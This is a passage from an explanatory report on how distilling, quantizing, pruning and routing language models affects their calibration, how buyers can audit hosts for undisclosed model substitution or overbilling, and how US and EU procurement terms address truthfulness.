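| Demonstrations with CaOPD | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.266 | 70.6% | 69.9% | 0.228 |
| Successful attempts | 80.6% | 93.5% | 0.157 | 66.2% | 97.3% | 0.298 |
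| Successful attempts with CaOPD | 80.3% | 77.0% | 0.141 | 70.9% | 65.2% | 0.133 |

The paper's figures don't support its claim that ordinary distillation makes overconfidence worse. Average confidence rose in all eight comparisons (two models, two tasks and two forms of distillation), but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed every time. The results with CaOPD support the weaker conclusion that ordinary distillation leaves models far more overconfident than they need to be.

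Distillation damaged the ranking of answers by confidence in two of the eight comparisons. The researchers measured how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as failures. On tool use, training on demonstrations cut this rate from 40% to 8.5% for Qwen3-8B, which began giving nearly every answer full confidence. CaOPD raised the rate to 56%.

CaOPD reduced accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points in any comparison, and it adds nothing to the cost of running the finished model. Training on successful attempts already generates the eight tries, so the developer only has to mark them, while training on demonstrations requires eight extra tries per question. Fewer than eight gave confidence targets that were too coarse, and more than eight helped little. If no program can mark the answers, the developer can compare them with the teacher's, which gave only slightly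 worse calibration.

The correction carried over only partly to new subjects. When Qwen3-8B was trained on tool use and tested on chemistry, CaOPD reduced the calibration error from 0.599 to 0.358 but didn't improve the ranking. When it was trained on chemistry and tested on tool use, it was right 65% of the time but stated an average confidence of 95%, almost as overconfident as without the correction.

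### Overconfident teachers and deliberate transfer

A teacher can also be overconfident without seeing the answer. *Trust the Uncertain Teacher* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined this in small programs that sort text into categories, such as 77 kinds of request to a bank. Ordinary training had pushed the teacher's probabilities towards a single category, and students that copied them were overconfident too.

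As a remedy, the researchers first retrain the teacher with a reward for spreading its probability across categories on hard examples. Then, where the teacher's top category is still wrong, they move some of that category's probability to the correct one. If the teacher gave 80% to "lost card" and 10% to the correct "stolen card", the paper's settings would move 40 points, leaving "lost card" at 40% and "stolen card" at 50%.

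On the banking requests, average confidence in wrong answers was 28% with this method, compared with 75–86% for three other distillation methods. The AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones rose from 0.83 with plain distillation to 0.92. The retrained teacher was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, but its students were more accurate, so a developer who picked the teacher by accuracy alone would have chosen the one that produced worse students. The benefit was much smaller with only a few categories, and these programs are far simpler than a chatbot.

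*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026), a doctoral thesis, also finds that distillation doesn't necessarily transfer calibration, but it takes a different approach. The small model gives a range of probabilities wide enough to include the large model's with a chosen level of certainty. An extension passes a query to the large model when the small one can't be relied on to agree with it. This protects the buyer against differences between the two models, but not against mistakes that both make.

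### What quantization changes

Quantization involves no teacher, but rounding a model's numbers shifts its probabilities a little. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a broad test of the effects in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*. They stored eight open models in 4 bits and compared them with the originals on nine sets of questions. Depending on the quantization method, calibration error got worse in 58–67% of the 72 combinations, and accuracy in 76–85%. Calibration therefore often suffered, but an accuracy test would have raised an alarm even more often. (These percentages count how often the models got worse, not by how much.)

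The effect on abstention was more worrying. In one set of questions, the models had to decide whether a passage contained the answer. After one common type of quantization, the compressed models made the same decision as the originals only 74% of the time, and the share of questions they treated as answerable shifted by 23 percentage points on average. Close decisions are the most likely to flip, since a small change can reverse a 51–49 split but not a 95–5 one.

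This kind of quantization uses sample texts to decide which numbers to keep most precise. Yang and colleagues took three-quarters of the samples from questions the original model was most undecided about. Agreement rose to 85%, the shift fell to 10 points, and the finished model cost no more to run. The same mix did less well on tests where every question had an answer, so a developer has to choose samples that suit the intended use.

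Milder quantization seems to do less harm. *Bits or permutations* (Khan, Logesh L and Misri, 2026) tested two very small Qwen3 models and found that accuracy barely changed when their numbers were rounded to 8 or 6 bits. At 4 bits, calibration error rose from 0.182 to 0.332 in the smaller model and from 0.240 to 0.284 in the larger one, but accuracy also fell, by 14 and 6 points respectively. Averaging four runs of the smaller 4-bit model, with the answer options in different orders, cut its calibration error to 0.09. But those four runs read slightly more data than one run of the original model, which cancelled the efficiency gained by quantizing.

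Other studies found little or no harm:

- Cacioli (2026) put the same 3,000 questions to Llama-3-8B at roughly 5 bits and at 16 bits in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*. AUROC changed by no more than 0.04 in any of four subjects. A different measure, which adjusts for how hard the model finds each subject, moved the arts from last place to first. Cacioli attributes this to the adjustment rather than to any change in the model's ability to spot its errors.
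- *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports only minor changes in average confidence, with slightly lower confidence at 4 bits and larger drops on a few tasks.
- *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that quantization often improved calibration in models that match images with text, if their training data had been carefully selected. But quantizing the part that handles text raised calibration error by 98%.

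Most of these language models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to large commercial models. Still, the results suggest that 4-bit versions need much closer checking than 8-bit ones.

### What pruning changes

Pruning makes a model cheaper by removing parts of it. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports that calibration got worse in Mistral and Llama models as researchers removed more of their attention layers, the parts that relate each token to the others. Small changes in the models' scores could alter their confidence without altering their answers.

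A developer can often correct a model's average confidence afterwards, but restoring the ranking of its answers by confidence is harder. *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (2026) shows this in models that answer questions about images, where pruning discarded parts of each image rather than parts of the model. A confidence correction fitted before pruning no longer worked, but refitting it reduced every calibration error to 0.07 or less. The correction only rescaled the confidence figures, so their order stayed the same. With one pruning method, AUROC remained at 0.674, compared with 0.801 before pruning.

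### Whether the loss is inherent

Some loss is unavoidable. A single preferred answer doesn't show how uncertain the teacher model was, rounding erases small differences, and a small model may lack the capacity to recognise all its errors.

Much of the loss in these studies, though, comes from what developers choose to optimize. The Zhang, Kim and Yang teams each recovered a good part of it by changing the training targets or the sample texts, without making the finished model more expensive to run. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) applies the same idea to pruning by making calibration one of its aims.

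A comparison of commercial models by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that calibration depends on developers' choices. On the chemistry questions, stated confidence was about 99% for both Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro, although they got 63% and 72% right. It was 61% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was right about as often as Flash-Lite. Stated confidence therefore differed far more between the companies than between Google's cheap and expensive models. Neither company has published enough about its training to show whether distillation was responsible.

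A model can be cheaper without being worse at assessing its own limits. Price competition is more likely to do harm indirectly, if it leads developers to skip the marked questions and extra tests that would reveal a loss of this ability.

### What to test after each step

Suppose the insurer's original assistant gets 900 of 1,000 test questions right. Its confidence is below 80% on 70 of its 100 wrong answers, and the insurer sends those to staff, so 30 errors reach customers. A compressed version gives the same answers, but its confidence is below 80% on only 10 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is still 90%, but 90 errors now reach customers.

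If compression has only raised all the confidence figures, the insurer can catch the 70 errors again by setting a higher cut-off. If it has mixed up the ranking of right and wrong answers, the insurer can catch those errors only by sending many more right answers to staff.

A developer or buyer can look for both problems as follows:

1. Record the original model's answers, confidence figures and refusals on a fixed set of questions with known answers, none of them used in training.
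2. Run the same questions after each compression step, because a test at the end won't show which step caused a problem.
3. Compare the results using the old confidence cut-off, which shows what would happen if nobody adjusted it.
4. Choose a new cut-off on half of the questions. On the other half, compare error rates at the same share of questions answered.

The third step matters because compression can make a cut-off set for the original model unsafe. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that cut-offs refitted to the compressed model kept the risk of error below a 10% target at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Quantization affected the share of questions answered more than the risk of error, so a buyer may keep its error rate but have to send more work to staff.

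The most useful measurements and questions depend on the step:

| After | Measure again | Questions to include |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Average confidence in wrong answers, and AUROC | The buyer's own subject, plus one the training didn't cover |
| Quantization | Decisions to answer or decline that have changed, and errors at the same share answered | Questions on which the original was nearly undecided, and questions with no answer |
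| Pruning | Calibration error before and after refitting, and AUROC | Both routine and difficult questions |

The test needs enough wrong answers to measure reliably what share of them a cut-off catches. With 100 errors, that share will typically vary by about 5 percentage points by chance, so a fall from 70% to 65% could easily be noise, though a fall to 10% would be obvious. An assistant that is wrong on only 1% of routine questions would need 10,000 of them to produce 100 errors, so it takes less work to add difficult questions and report their results separately.

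Wang (2026) proposes in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that developers publish a "Distillation Loss Statement" that would state the intended use, the abilities the student model was supposed to keep, the tests, the losses found and the reasons for accepting them.

A buyer that never had access to the original model can still compare a new version with the one it tested before. If the service shows no confidence figures, the buyer can ask about both real and invented policy clauses and count the wrong answers and refusals. Because a host may quantize a model without announcing it, the buyer should repeat a short version of the test at regular intervals.

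## Finding out which model answers: routing and undisclosed substitution

A buyer's test results are a poor guide if a different model answers the buyer's later queries. This can happen openly, through a router, or secretly, through model substitution, where the provider bills for one model and runs another.

### How routers and cascades choose a model

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes routers from cascades by when they choose a model. A router chooses before any model has answered. It might use a small classifier, trained on past queries, to estimate how hard a question is or which models are likely to get it right.

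In a cascade, the cheap model answers first. Software then scores how reliable the answer looks, for example from the model's token probabilities or from whether repeated samples agree, and sends the query to the expensive model if the score is below a cut-off.

Some routers, such as RouteLLM, learn from people's preferences. RouteLLM trains on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. If voters prefer confident-sounding answers, as raters did in the preference-data study described earlier, such a router might learn to send queries to a cheap model that gives confident but wrong answers.

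Cascades give a seller its own reason to want good self-assessment. Suppose a cheap model costs the seller 0.1 cents per answer, an expensive one costs 1 cent, and the cheap one gets 20 of every 100 queries wrong. The seller wants to catch 16 of those errors. If the cheap model's confidence ranks its answers well, escalating the 25 least confident ones might be enough, for a total of 10 + 25 = 35 cents. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the seller has to escalate 80 queries to catch 16 errors. The total is then 10 + 80 = 90 cents, only 10 cents less than using the expensive model for every query.

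Good self-assessment therefore saves this seller 55 cents per 100 queries, whether or not any customer notices it. Xing's argument omits this saving. However, the seller can withhold the confidence scores, so the customer may never learn which answers were doubtful.

### What one calibrated cascade saved

In *UCCI*, Kotte (2026) tested a cascade of this kind on searches from a photo-management system. The models had to turn a short query into structured fields, such as camera, lens and shutter speed. The small model had 4 billion parameters and the large one 12 billion.

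UCCI works in three steps:

1. The small model answers. For each token, the software takes the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest options. If "Canon" has 70% and "Nikon" 20%, the gap is 0.5. One minus the average gap is the uncertainty score.
2. The developer uses 22,500 queries with known answers to fit a curve that converts the score into a probability of error. The curve can never fall as uncertainty rises.
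3. On another 15,000 queries, the developer finds the cheapest cut-off that still meets an accuracy target.

The conversion reduced calibration error from 0.12 to 0.03, although Kotte's chart shows this for the same queries used to fit the curve. Because the curve never falls, it can't assign a safer-looking query a higher probability of error than a riskier-looking one. The conversion lets the developer set the cut-off as a probability of error.

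Kotte proves that a single cut-off is the cheapest rule based on this score if the large model costs more, the error probabilities are calibrated, and the large model is as accurate on escalated queries as on the rest. The last assumption could easily fail, since a query that a small model gets wrong may also be hard for a large one. It held here, as the large model's F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong fields, was 0.928 on escalated queries and 0.932 overall.

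Kotte reports that the cascade reached an F1 of 0.91 on 37,500 test queries and cost 31% less than using the large model for every query. But the cost formula includes only the large model's cost for escalated queries, even though the small model has to answer first to produce the score. If a small-model answer costs 1 and a large-model answer costs 3.02, the reported average cost of 2.08 implies that the cascade escalated about 53.5% of queries. Including the small model's cost for every query raises the average to 1 + 0.535 × 3.02 = 2.62 and reduces the saving to about 13%.

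At that price ratio, the seller might do better by choosing a model at random. Sending a random 74% of queries to the large model and the rest to the small one would give an F1 of roughly 0.91 at a cost of 2.5. The cascade has a clear advantage only when the price gap is wider. If the large model cost ten times as much as the small one, the cascade would cost about 6.4, random choice 7.7 and the large model alone 10. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much per answer as GPT-6 Luna in the bill worked out earlier, so a cascade between commercial models can save much more.

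### How an escalation signal can mislead

In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) used semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning, to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. They found several ways a score can look good in tests and still be useless for routing.

On made-up arithmetic problems, semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers per question, predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another. A rule based only on the number of digits and operations in each problem scored 0.84 and 0.83, so the sampling gave little or no advantage.

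In the same comparison, entropy also worked well on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, scoring 0.87 for a model with 1 billion parameters. A measure of difficulty based on the number of steps in the worked solution scored only 0.65, even though it used information a real router wouldn't have.

But escalating a question the small model gets wrong helps only if the larger model gets it right. Entropy was worse at predicting this than at predicting the small model's errors, and its AUROC fell to 0.73 for whether the 12-billion-parameter model would correct the error. Both models failed on 43% of the questions, and escalating those only wastes money.

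On some benchmarks, even a perfect router would gain little over the large model. On the arithmetic problems, the gain would have been only 2 percentage points. It would have been larger on GSM8K, where the small model got 37% right, the large one got 48%, and a perfect router would have got 57%. The real router got 53% on GSM8K by escalating 56% of questions to the large model. It beat the large model alone because it kept some correct answers that the large model would have replaced with wrong ones.

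That router was nevertheless too expensive. If one small-model answer costs 1 unit and one large-model answer costs *g*, drawing *k* samples and escalating a share *r* of questions is cheaper than always using the large model only if:

*k* + *r* × *g* < *g*, or *g* > *k* ÷ (1 − *r*)

If the router takes ten samples from the small model and escalates 56% of questions to the large one, it saves money only when the large model costs more than about 23 times as much as the small one. Pishehvar and colleagues estimated the ratio at 12 from the models' sizes. Counting one small-model sample as one unit, the router therefore cost 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per question, 39% more than always using the large model. With five samples, the router detected errors about as well as with ten, cost between 9.8 and 11.6 units, and was at least as accurate as the large model.

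Small trials were misleading too. A signal that scored between 0.60 and 0.63 on 15 questions fell to between 0.50 and 0.53 on 100 questions, which is about chance.

### When the seller's best route is not the user's

Even a seller with an excellent escalation signal must decide how much a good answer is worth to it. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) models this decision as a game between one provider and one user who pays a flat subscription.

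The provider has a standard model and a reasoning model, which is slower and more expensive but more often right. The provider chooses which model tries a task first and how likely it is to switch to the reasoning model if the standard model fails. The user knows this policy and decides whether to prompt again after a failed answer or give up. Each try uses the provider's computing and the user's time. The provider also loses when the user abandons a task, because the user may cancel the subscription.

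The figures in this example are hypothetical:

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving the task on each try | 40% | 80% |
| Provider's cost per try | 0.1 cents | 0.5 cents |
| User's wait per try | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Average number of tries needed | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Provider's cost per solved task | 0.25 cents | 0.625 cents |
| User's wait per solved task | 25 seconds | 18.75 seconds |

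A user who thinks a solution is worth a minute of their time will keep trying with either model. The provider picks the standard model because each solved task costs it less, but the user would prefer the reasoning model, which solves the task about six seconds sooner on average. The provider and the user prefer the same model only when it has both the lower cost and the shorter wait per solved task.

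The conflict can be worse when only the reasoning model is worth the wait. Users will give up on the standard model after it fails, but the provider may still route them to it if losing those users costs the provider little.

In an extreme case, the provider gains by deliberately slowing its service. Suppose each abandoned task costs it only 0.1 cents in expected lost subscriptions. If the standard model takes more than 24 seconds to answer, another try with a 40% chance of success isn't worth the wait, so the user leaves after one failure. The provider's average cost per task falls from 0.25 cents to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 cents. Slowing the service saves money in this way whenever losing a task costs the provider less than the cheapest way of solving it. Mahmood compares the slowdown to a hidden price increase by a company that can't raise its subscription fee because of competition.

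The result is theoretical, and Mahmood doesn't show that any company does this. The theoretical model has only one provider, and its user always makes a first attempt, however slow the service. Real users rarely know the routing policy, and a rival offering faster answers would make customers more costly to lose. Mahmood suggests that guarantees, or letting users choose their own AI model, could also protect users.

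Mahmood finds that escalation rarely benefits a provider that learns of a failure only when the user complains or asks again. This doesn't necessarily contradict the case for cascades, because a cascade like UCCI estimates the risk of error before the user sees the answer.

A provider that sends queries to a stronger model only after a complaint will never escalate a wrong answer that the user believes. The session ends, so the error costs the provider no more than a correct answer. Even a provider with a reliable confidence score has little financial reason to spend more on such queries. Cascades therefore encourage providers to develop self-assessment, but to use it mainly to catch errors that customers would notice.

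### What happened to ChatGPT's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped this automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to its low-priced Go plan. According to the release note quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, free users would get GPT-5.2 Instant by default "to maximise choice". They could still select the Thinking model from a menu.

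The news summary *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) attributes the rollback to a fall in daily users. It reports that in four months the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but had also reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because they preferred speed to better answers. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost-cutting.

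Both explanations could be right. In Mahmood's terms, many free users may have had tasks that weren't worth a long wait, in which case the cheap model suited both them and OpenAI. But people notice a delay at once and may never notice a wrong answer, so the fall in use doesn't show that the slower answers were worth less to them. It does suggest that a consumer company can lose users by using more computation to answer them, even if the answers improve.

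OpenAI has changed the default model several times since:

- In May 2026, it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).
- Later, an OpenAI help page listed GPT-5.6 Luna as the default for Free and Go users. Luna also powered their "Think" option, so choosing it didn't give them a stronger model.
- In October 2026, it began bringing GPT-6 to every tier, as Moon (2026) reported in *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*.

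Automatic selection has since returned in Dots, OpenAI's personal agents. Sood (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* that Dots now choose a model for each task and can use several models on one task. The choices include GPT-6 Astra and the faster GPT-6.1 Terra. A buyer who has tested only Astra therefore doesn't know how reliable Dots will be. It is unclear whether ordinary chats on the Plus and Pro plans still switch automatically.

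### Why a host might serve a different model

Model substitution happens when a customer pays for a particular model and the host secretly serves something else, so a company that discloses its router isn't practising it.

A host can increase its profit by secretly serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Suppose it charges $3 per million tokens for a model that costs $2 to run, and has a substitute that costs $0.50. Serving the substitute on 10% of requests lowers the average cost to $1.85 and raises the profit from $1.00 to $1.15. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the substitute could be a smaller model from the same family or a quantized copy of the advertised one. A host might also switch models for reasons other than profit, such as heavy demand.

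A confidence cut-off chosen for the advertised model may let through many more errors from a substitute, as can also happen when a model is compressed. Substitution is therefore riskier for a buyer that relies on a model's self-assessment than for one that checks every answer.

### What audits can detect

Audits look for statistical differences across many responses, because a host running the genuine model may still produce different text from the auditor's own copy. Cai and colleagues compared outputs directly, using 100 queries with the models' randomness switched off, and the outputs from various services never exactly matched those of their local copy. Differences in hardware and software were probably enough to change the wording.

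One method trains a classifier to recognise each model's style. In earlier research, this distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of the same series with about 80%. But when Cai and colleagues used the method to tell four models from their own 8-bit versions, accuracy was between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing.

Another method, model equality testing, collects short responses from the host and from a trusted copy of the model. It then checks whether tokens in the same position match less often between the two sets than within each set. It rarely detected quantization in smaller models. With larger models, it did no better than chance when only 20% of the responses came from the quantized version.

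Benchmark scores also did little to reveal a substitution, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% in 8-bit form. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model. Asking the model for its name reveals its family at best, and the host can change the reply with a hidden instruction.

#### IRIS: asking for random strings

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, which is designed to detect hosts that swap in another model on only some requests. IRIS prompts the model for random numbers or strings. Models generate random output poorly, and each has its own biases, such as overusing certain digits. A classifier trained on genuine samples flags responses that look wrong for the advertised model.

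Suppose half of a substitute's responses are recognisable, and the host uses it for 10% of requests. Each query then has a 5% chance of exposing it, and after 60 queries the chance of at least one telltale response is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%

The genuine model must also produce such responses very rarely, or false alarms would force the auditor to use many more queries.

The researchers simulated a host that swapped in a different model on 30% of requests, using real responses from 17 models on OpenRouter. With 80 queries per audit, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average and raised false alarms 1.7% of the time. When the substitute was in its library, IRIS estimated the share of affected requests to within about 4 percentage points. When it wasn't, IRIS still detected 78% of cases.

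These averages cover 218 of the 272 pairs of models. The other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, often because the models were closely related. If IRIS detected no substitutions in those pairs, its average detection rate across all 272 would be about 68%. A dishonest host has good reason to substitute a closely related model, since customers are also less likely to notice the difference.

A host might also recognise an unusual request for random digits and answer it with the genuine model. Zhang and colleagues ran tests with hosts that knew about the probes, but also cite research in which a weaker model learned to imitate another model's fingerprint.

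#### API-TAIL: scoring ordinary answers

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ordinary prompts, which a host would find harder to recognise. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the advertised model and measures how likely that copy would be to produce each of the host's responses. If all the responses are slightly unlikely, the host may just be using a different temperature, so the method adjusts for that. It then counts the responses that still look very unlikely and flags the host if there are more than honest hosts would produce under a range of normal settings.

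The researchers tested it on 26 endpoints that they had classified as honest from documentation and a short check. Each endpoint was one host's version of an open model, and none had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in usage fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

They also built mixtures of responses to see how often an audit would catch a dishonest host. This table shows the results for 200 ordinary requests to a host that advertised Qwen3.8-27B:

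| Substitute | Caught at 5% substitution | Caught at 10% | Caught at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

At 10% substitution, doubling the audit to 400 requests raised the detection rate from 69% to 93% for the outside host's copy of the previous release. It didn't help with the copy on the developer's platform, which the audit almost always missed. The two copies were nominally the same model, so a detection rate measured on one host's version may not apply to another's.

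API-TAIL also includes 8-bit and 4-bit quantized versions in its range of honest settings, and endpoints that served 4-bit versions passed the audit when responses were short. A buyer who cares about quantization therefore needs a different test. The method can also wrongly flag an honest host that adds its own hidden instructions to every prompt. It flagged one such endpoint, which disclosed the practice, in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones.

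#### Checks that need the host's help

Some hosts report the probabilities of the tokens they generate. Comparing these with the probabilities from a genuine copy of the model can reveal even quantization, but the host can stop reporting them. Trusted hardware, which can certify what software and model a machine is running, gives stronger evidence. In Cai and colleagues' test, it cut tokens generated per second by 15% with one request at a time and by under 3% with 64 at a time. The buyer has to trust the chip maker instead of the host, and the host has to agree to install the hardware.

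### Demonstrated and possible substitution

Most of these detection rates come from dishonest hosts that the researchers simulated, so they don't show how common substitution is.

The strongest evidence of real substitution comes from shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to other companies' models. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which about 45.8% of the endpoints tested failed a fingerprint check. One sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a far smaller open model. They also cite measurements showing silent downgrades, switched models and incorrect bills at other intermediaries. A failed fingerprint check doesn't prove deliberate fraud, since a host can misconfigure its service, but an accident seems unlikely to explain GLM-4-9B being sold as GPT-5.

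The evidence on better-known hosts is more reassuring. The low flag rates for Mei and colleagues' 26 endpoints suggest that those hosts mostly served the model they advertised, or something very close to it. IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of OpenRouter hosts serving the same open model, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to quantization and differences in low-level software. This result is a good reason to test the host as well as the model, but it doesn't show that any host lied.

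None of these studies found a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic secretly serving a cheaper model through its own service. Such a case would be difficult to detect because API-TAIL needs a copy of the advertised model, which an outsider can't get if the model is closed, and IRIS needs a trusted source of genuine responses. When the developer is the only source, an auditor can detect a change over time but can't easily tell which version is genuine.

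### Overbilling for repeated samples

A seller can also overcharge while running the model it advertised. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a seller that generates several answers to a question, returns the most common one and charges for all of them. To avoid waste, the seller promises to stop as soon as the answers agree enough to meet a published rule. It also shows the customer every answer in order.

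Suppose the rule is to stop when any answer has appeared twice. The insurer asks for a deductible, and the model answers "$500" and then "$500". An honest seller stops and bills for two answers. A dishonest one can continue:

1. It generates another answer, which happens to be "$1,000".
2. It moves this answer ahead of the last one and reports "$500, $1,000, $500". The rule now seems to have required three answers.
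3. It generates "$250" and reports "$500, $1,000, $250, $500", doubling the honest bill.
4. If the next answer is "$500", moving it forward would trigger the rule too early, so the seller discards it and stops.

The model really did produce every answer on the list, and the list obeys the published rule. Only the order is false.

Qiu and colleagues simulated this with a more realistic rule, which stops when the leading answer is at least 95% likely to be the model's most common one. Their dishonest seller also stopped before its list became suspicious enough to fail the best possible statistical test of a single query, set to accuse an honest seller no more than 10% of the time. The table shows how many unnecessary answers it could add per question:

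| Questions | Llama-3.2-3B: average | Llama-3.2-3B: median | Qwen2.5-7B: average | Qwen2.5-7B: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 22.8 | 0 | 18.2 | 0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 101 | 5 | 82 | 3 |

The averages are far above the medians because a few questions account for most of the overcharge. These tend to be questions on which the model's responses are split between two answers, and on which a buyer has the most reason to want repeated samples.

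The extra answers can also distort the confidence estimate. In the insurer's example, the two honest answers agree, so their semantic entropy is 0, but the four reported answers have an entropy of 1.04. The insurer might therefore send a good answer to its staff.

Qiu and colleagues show that this fraud is possible but do not show that any seller commits it. A seller that committed it often would be easier to catch, because an auditor could combine the evidence from many queries. A buyer can avoid the problem by ordering a fixed number of samples itself, as in the ten-sample check costed earlier. The seller then has no stopping rule to exploit, but the buyer pays for all ten samples even when the first few agree.

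## Writing self-assessment into a purchase

A buyer has the most power over a seller before signing a contract, when it can still go elsewhere. That is the time to specify how often an assistant may be wrong, how often it may decline to answer, and what the seller owes if the assistant exceeds either limit. US federal agencies already have to include terms about truthfulness when they buy language models, but the standard terms set no such limits.

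### What public buyers now require

The American rules began with Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", a mainly political order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It lets agencies buy only language models that follow two principles, ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking". Models "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" (Federal Register, 2025).

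*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a December 2025 memo by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, sets out how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must include terms on both principles in every new request for bids for a language model. They must also ask for basic documents, such as a model card, which often summarises the model's training, risks and test scores. They may ask for more, including scores for honesty and accuracy on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones. That optional request is the closest the memo comes to self-assessment, and the memo sets no minimum score. It lapses after two years unless the office extends it.

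Agencies have turned the principle into contract language in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) tells purchasing staff to set minimum accuracy thresholds but suggests none. Its standard clause drops the phrase about acknowledging uncertainty, but contractors must document the subjects on which a system is less reliable and must not configure it in a way that "obscures or misrepresents the limits of the system's reliability or authority". A model that sounds certain about everything arguably breaks that rule, though a contractor could claim that a warning in the manual is enough.

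The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, kept the phrase. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, and "must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". It is unclear whether "reasonable efforts" also applies to the second duty.

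A bigger weakness is that the phrase describes the evidence rather than what the model knows. Court records show which county contained the farm in the 1963 Arkansas case, so the information is neither incomplete nor contradictory. A model that never learned the answer and invents a county therefore breaks the general duty to be truthful, but not the duty to acknowledge uncertainty.

Some of the other terms are easier to test:

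| Term | Source | Can a buyer test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory | Executive order, GSA clause | Partly, by giving the model documents that conflict, but there is no pass mark |
| Minimum accuracy threshold | Department of Energy letter | Yes, once the agency fills in a number and a set of questions |
| Document the subjects on which the system is less reliable | Department of Energy clause | Yes, by testing inside and outside those subjects |
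| Report a material loss of truthfulness within seven days of identifying it | GSA clause | Only by measuring before and after a change |
| Let the government run automated tests for truthfulness | GSA clause | Yes, but the government chooses what counts as failure |

The seven-day rule discourages contractors from testing their models, because they have to give notice only if they identify a loss. The government's right to run its own tests is therefore more valuable than the promise of notice.

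The GSA clause had been in effect for less than seven weeks by early December 2026, so it is too early to judge its enforcement. The government can suspend use of a model at any time. If it ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor owes the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order. The June draft allowed this charge only if the contractor had received written notice and failed to fix the problem, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The Department of Energy's clause also gives the contractor time to correct a problem. After that, the agency can withhold payment and record the failure in the contractor's performance history.

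Public buyers in the EU can use voluntary model contract clauses, which a network of buyers backed by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems requires an appropriate level of accuracy and leaves the figures to an annex. A buyer could add a limit on confident errors there, but the clauses don't include one. Britain's *Guidelines for AI Procurement*, from 2020, advise buyers to consider a system's limitations when they compare bids, but don't set a figure either.

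### How much quality counts against price

A requirement affects who wins a contract only if the buyer's selection method takes it into account. *FAR Class Deviation 26-08*, the US Department of Homeland Security's version of part of the federal purchasing rules, lists three methods that treat price differently. Suppose one company's assistant costs $100,000 a year and gets 8% of its answers wrong, while another's costs $120,000 and gets 3% wrong.

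- Under "lowest price technically acceptable", the cheaper assistant wins if the agency allows 10% errors or sets no limit. The better one wins if the limit is 5%.
- Under "tradeoff", the agency can pay more for better quality. With 50,000 answers a year, the better assistant avoids 2,500 errors, so it is worth the extra $20,000 if an error costs more than $8.
- Under "highest technically rated with a fair and reasonable price", the better assistant wins if its errors count towards the technical rating and $120,000 is a reasonable price.

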